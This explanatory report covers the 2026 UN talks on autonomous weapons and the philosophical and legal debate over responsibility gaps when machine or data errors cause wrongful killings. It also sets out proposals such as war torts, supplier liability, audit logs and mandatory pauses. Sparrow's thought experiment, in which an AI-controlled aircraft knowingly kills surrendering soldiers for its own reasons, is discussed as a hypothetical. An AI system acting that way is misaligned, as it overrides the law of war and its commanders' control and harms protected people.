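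Russia had set out its position in September. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods, and it sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to have advantages under the law of war. Precise weapons might spare some civilians, but that would depend on the accuracy of the target information as well as of the weapon. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a place for discussion. Diplomats told the Greek outlet Infocom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings during the conference.

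The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Israel had argued at the expert group that existing law was sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. China's position in September was less clear. It supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The conference ended past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after hours of argument over a few words. Some delegations rejected "negotiate", so the others settled for a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", and the Associated Press as "elaborate". The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol.

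This is more than states achieved in 2021, because the group must now deliver a product by a set date. But its subject is how existing law applies, which may make it harder to add the new bans the Red Cross wants. A single state will still be able to block a binding protocol in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. According to another Anews report, it urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that states had shut campaigners and other observers out of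 many of the discussions.

Different counts of support circulated during these weeks. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, while the Red Cross referred to 163 that had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October. That resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding, so backing it doesn't show that a state wants a treaty.

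Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or negotiate among themselves, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty made without consensus could contain a much stricter rule on human control, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty.

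## Whether a machine's error can leave nobody responsible

A commander who signs an order based on a false record may lack control over the attack and still not deserve blame for it. If the analysts, engineers and other officers involved all have the same excuse, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing in which a machine played a part. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some think it is reason enough not to use autonomous weapons, while others deny that it exists or worry more that institutions will blame the wrong person.

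### Why learning machines seemed to create a gap

The term "responsibility gap" probably comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

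A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, and uses this to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was acting on what it had learned on Mars. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so an error doesn't prove that the design was faulty. Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap in responsibility, because giving up such machines was unrealistic.

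Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He considers this the minimum respect armies owe their enemies, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

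In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a mistake, because the aircraft knows that they are surrendering and has its own reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

The programmers would deserve blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and then responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. An autonomous machine can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

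The commander seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choice.

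That leaves the machine, but blaming it makes sense only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires real suffering, the kind that would make people feel remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, so there would be little point in building it.

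Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control them but understand too little to be blamed. An army could declare its commanders responsible, but it would then sometimes punish them for things they could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the commanders who deploy them.

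Sparrow's argument concerns machines far more independent than any in the earlier sections, and he accepted that existing weapons were comparable to artillery. His example also rules out mistakes. At Minab, the missiles did not select their target, and the error was people's mistaken belief about the building. Sparrow comes closer to that case when he discusses fighter pilots who rely on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong, but leaves the question open.

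### Whether the gap survives the replies

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and forced them to fight, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, even if the child or machine is nearly competent.

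They do find a smaller gap, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and collapsed after a once-in-300-years rainfall, nobody is to blame.

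For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the standard of reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who failed in one of these jobs would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this result provided that the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk is as low as the technology allows. They add that a party can owe compensation without deserving blame, like a company that sells a valuable drug with a rare side effect.

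The same test can be applied to target lists. In the earlier example of 1,000 seven-year-old entries, about 34 were wrong. Suppose that checking recent photographs would reveal 90 per cent of the errors (both rates are invented):

Errors that someone should have caught: 34 × 0.90 ≈ 31

Errors that may be nobody's fault: 34 − 31 = 3

So there is a responsibility gap, but it is small if the check was feasible. An army that skipped the check can't claim that all 34 errors were unavoidable.

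The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 by examining what a commander controls. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The commander did not control whether those particular soldiers died, because under the same order the drone might have attacked someone else or nobody. But he did control whether people in the region faced the risk. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies but is plainly responsible.

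The commander, unlike the killer, may have meant well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may deserve no blame but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's point about control, but it shows only that the commander must account for the risk. Sparrow wanted someone who could fairly be punished. How much blame the commander deserves depends largely on what he knew. Himmelreich expects armies to test autonomous weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. The published accounts of Minab don't mention a comparable figure for the target database. The officers there controlled whether missiles hit the building, but apparently did not know what it had become.

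### Accepting responsibility in advance

Sparrow noted that armed forces prefer a simpler solution, in which whoever deploys a weapon accepts responsibility for the risk that it will go wrong. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among a weapon's creators and their military and civilian superiors. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does.

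Sparrow complains that blaming the commander is unfair, but this complaint is weaker if the commander agreed to take responsibility. However, although a person can agree to resign, explain or pay compensation, signing a form does not make them guilty of a crime. Accepting responsibility also means little without consequences. George Tenet publicly accepted responsibility for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as General McKenzie did for the Kabul drone strike, and no penalty was reported for either man.

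Limiting the promise to *known* risks also rewards people for not finding out about others. The Patriot Project Office, which never worked out how long a battery could safely run, could have pleaded ignorance of the limit. A sensible rule would also cover risks that a person could easily have discovered.

Commanders are also responsible for refusing to use a machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may also have "dirty hands" after choosing a slower or less discriminating human process when AI could reasonably have reduced the harm to civilians. That is fair if someone has shown that the AI would reduce the harm, but the evidence from Somalia shows that commanders rarely have such proof.

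### Bad data and the problem of many hands

A stale record usually involves small mistakes by many people. At Minab, the small failures between the analyst's remark and the commanders' approval would not have led to the school's destruction if someone else had checked the building.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" as one of four obstacles to accountability for computer systems (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. The problem doesn't depend on autonomy, since responsibility was just as scattered in Belgrade, where the officer worked from paper maps. Software can make the problem worse by hiding where a claim came from.

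A situation closer to Matthias's gap arises when software itself produces the false claim. A person presumably wrote the Minab entry, and it was once true, whereas Lavender could mark a man as a militant without anyone ever having examined him. Yet people chose the training data and the threshold, and according to Abraham's sources they knew some of the names were wrong. In Himmelreich's view, they have to answer for that risk.

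When a strike goes wrong because of bad data, somebody is usually responsible, but often no one person's fault seems large enough to match the harm. Ten people might each deserve a reprimand for a strike that killed more than 150, and the families may reasonably feel that ten reprimands are not enough. Compensation or a public explanation can still address the harm, since neither requires a single culprit.

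### The moral crumple zone

Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person gets most of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. An indirect reading suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the control room was badly designed. Newspapers still mainly blamed "human error", and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

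Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, is closer to a failure of input data. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Investigators criticised both the crew and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

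Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators saw a message implying that the dose had not been delivered. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

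The clearest military example is the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for Lieutenant White's death, although by Hawley's account the director had not meant to fire. But commanders took no action against the crews who shot down Iran Air 655 and the Tornado, or against the team in Kabul. Armed forces seem at least as likely to excuse everyone as to pick a scapegoat.

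Elish's worry is still a good reason to be careful with rules that require human approval. If an officer must approve each strike with only 20 seconds and an old record to go on, the rule mainly ensures that there is someone to blame.

### Six proposals and one clinic

The invented case of the warehouse that became a clinic helps to compare the main proposals. Suppose the database entry is ten years old. Three years ago an analyst noticed an ambulance bay and recorded it in a system that doesn't feed the database. The office that runs the database kept postponing its review of old entries. The targeting software doesn't show dates, and the supplier's staff know that officers wrongly believe it checks for old records, but have told nobody. A targeting officer passes the entry on without thinking about its age. The commander knows that several in every hundred old entries are wrong, but orders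 no check and approves a missile strike that kills nine patients.

| Proposal | What it would require | Whom it would reach | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider command responsibility | A duty to order reasonable checks, with penalties even if no subordinate committed a crime | Commanders | Governments would be exposing their own officers to prosecution |
| Criminal liability for recklessness | Clear law that recklessness is enough for a war crime | Anyone who knew of the risk and ignored it | Proof of what each person knew, and the lack of a court with jurisdiction |
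| War torts | States that agree to pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful | The state | Cost, and governments' immunity from lawsuits |
| Supplier liability | Narrower legal protection for military contractors | Software companies | American case law |
| Named data owners with audit logs | An office responsible for each entry, and a record of every change and check | Database managers and reviewers | Staff shortages and secrecy |
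| Mandatory pause and independent audit | A law that suspends a system after grave civilian harm | The armed forces, and indirectly their suppliers | Reluctance to give up a tool during a war |

Under the existing rule in the Rome Statute, the commander would probably escape criminal liability as a superior, because no subordinate committed a crime. A wider rule would make him liable for failing to order a check. If recklessness were enough for guilt, he might also be liable, since he knew some of the entries were wrong, but the targeting officer would not be, because he never thought about the risk. Changing the Statute's general rules on guilt would take ratification by seven-eighths of its members, and the United States isn't one of them. Neither proposal would do much for the patients' families, who need money and an explanation as well as a conviction.

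**War torts.** A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) points out that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. A second article with the same main title (Crootof, 2022) describes a wider gap in the law, which gives civilians no individual remedy and makes nobody liable for lawful but unintended harm. It proposes that states pay for the harm they cause to civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful.

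The families of the nine patients would then not have to prove who had been careless. Crootof also expects the cost to give states a reason to prevent such deaths. Suppose a tenth of the 34 outdated sites have civilians inside, each strike on one costs the state $5 million, and an analyst's hour costs $100 (all invented figures). The payments would come to about $17 million, while checking each of the 1,000 entries for an hour would cost $100,000. The incentive would be weaker if the money came from a general fund instead of the budget of the command that skipped the check, and a rich state might pay without changing its practices.

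States would have to consent, and they have shown little sign of wanting to. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) notes that civilians often receive nothing even after unlawful attacks, for which states already owe compensation. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or that arise abroad. Both exclusions would apply to claims by the clinic's patients.

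**Supplier liability.** The main American precedent, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and so could not be opened against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

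1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that designing military equipment means balancing safety against combat performance, and that the law already protects the government when it makes such choices. If people could sue the contractor instead, the government would pay through higher prices. Contractors are not protected for every feature of everything the military buys. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards, the Court said, the government has no significant interest in that feature.

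The clinic's supplier would therefore have a good defence under *Boyle* if the military had considered displaying the dates and decided against it. If the military had bought a standard product without discussing the dates, the defence would be much weaker. Unless the military already knew that officers were relying on a check that did not exist, the defence would probably also fail on the third condition, because the supplier knew this and told nobody. A contract that leaves data quality to the government, which is Palantir's position on Maven, would not settle that question.

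The families would still face the exclusion for wartime combat, which courts have extended to some contractors. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued both the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. Courts have disagreed about how far the exclusion protects contractors who did something the military had not authorised. Congress could narrow this protection, for instance by denying it to suppliers that conceal a known danger.

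A proposal for **named data owners with audit logs** would give every target entry a responsible office and a deadline for checking it again. A log would record who changed the entry, who opened it and what evidence they saw. In the clinic's case, it would show that the review was missed, that the targeting officer didn't look at a photograph, and that the commander gave approval. It would include the analyst's remark only if the log covered both systems.

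The log would provide much of the evidence that the other proposals need, though it would not itself compensate or punish anyone. The defence secretary could order it without a treaty or a new crime. But the named owner could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Someone with 5,000 entries who spends an hour on each and works 1,600 hours a year would need more than three years to check them all. To be fair to owners, the rule should also let them block overdue entries from use, and hold managers responsible for providing enough staff.

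In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approval process would follow, along with a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. Hudson borrows the idea of an automatic stop from software engineering, where some companies stop releasing new versions of a service once its failures exceed an agreed limit.

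The obvious objection is that an army at war can't easily give up such a tool. Hudson himself reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it completely would have disrupted most of the campaign. An enemy could also try to trigger a pause with false reports of civilian deaths. Limiting the pause to comparable missions would reduce the disruption. After the strike on the clinic, the army could suspend only planned attacks on buildings with old, unchecked entries, and keep using the software against missile launchers it could see.

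A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on AI to software that supports target development, which the directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out. But as Hudson points out, the bill would not require a pause or a public explanation. A pause would come too late for the nine patients, but it would give auditors time, before the army attacked the next building on the list, to search the analyst's system for other remarks that had never reached the database.
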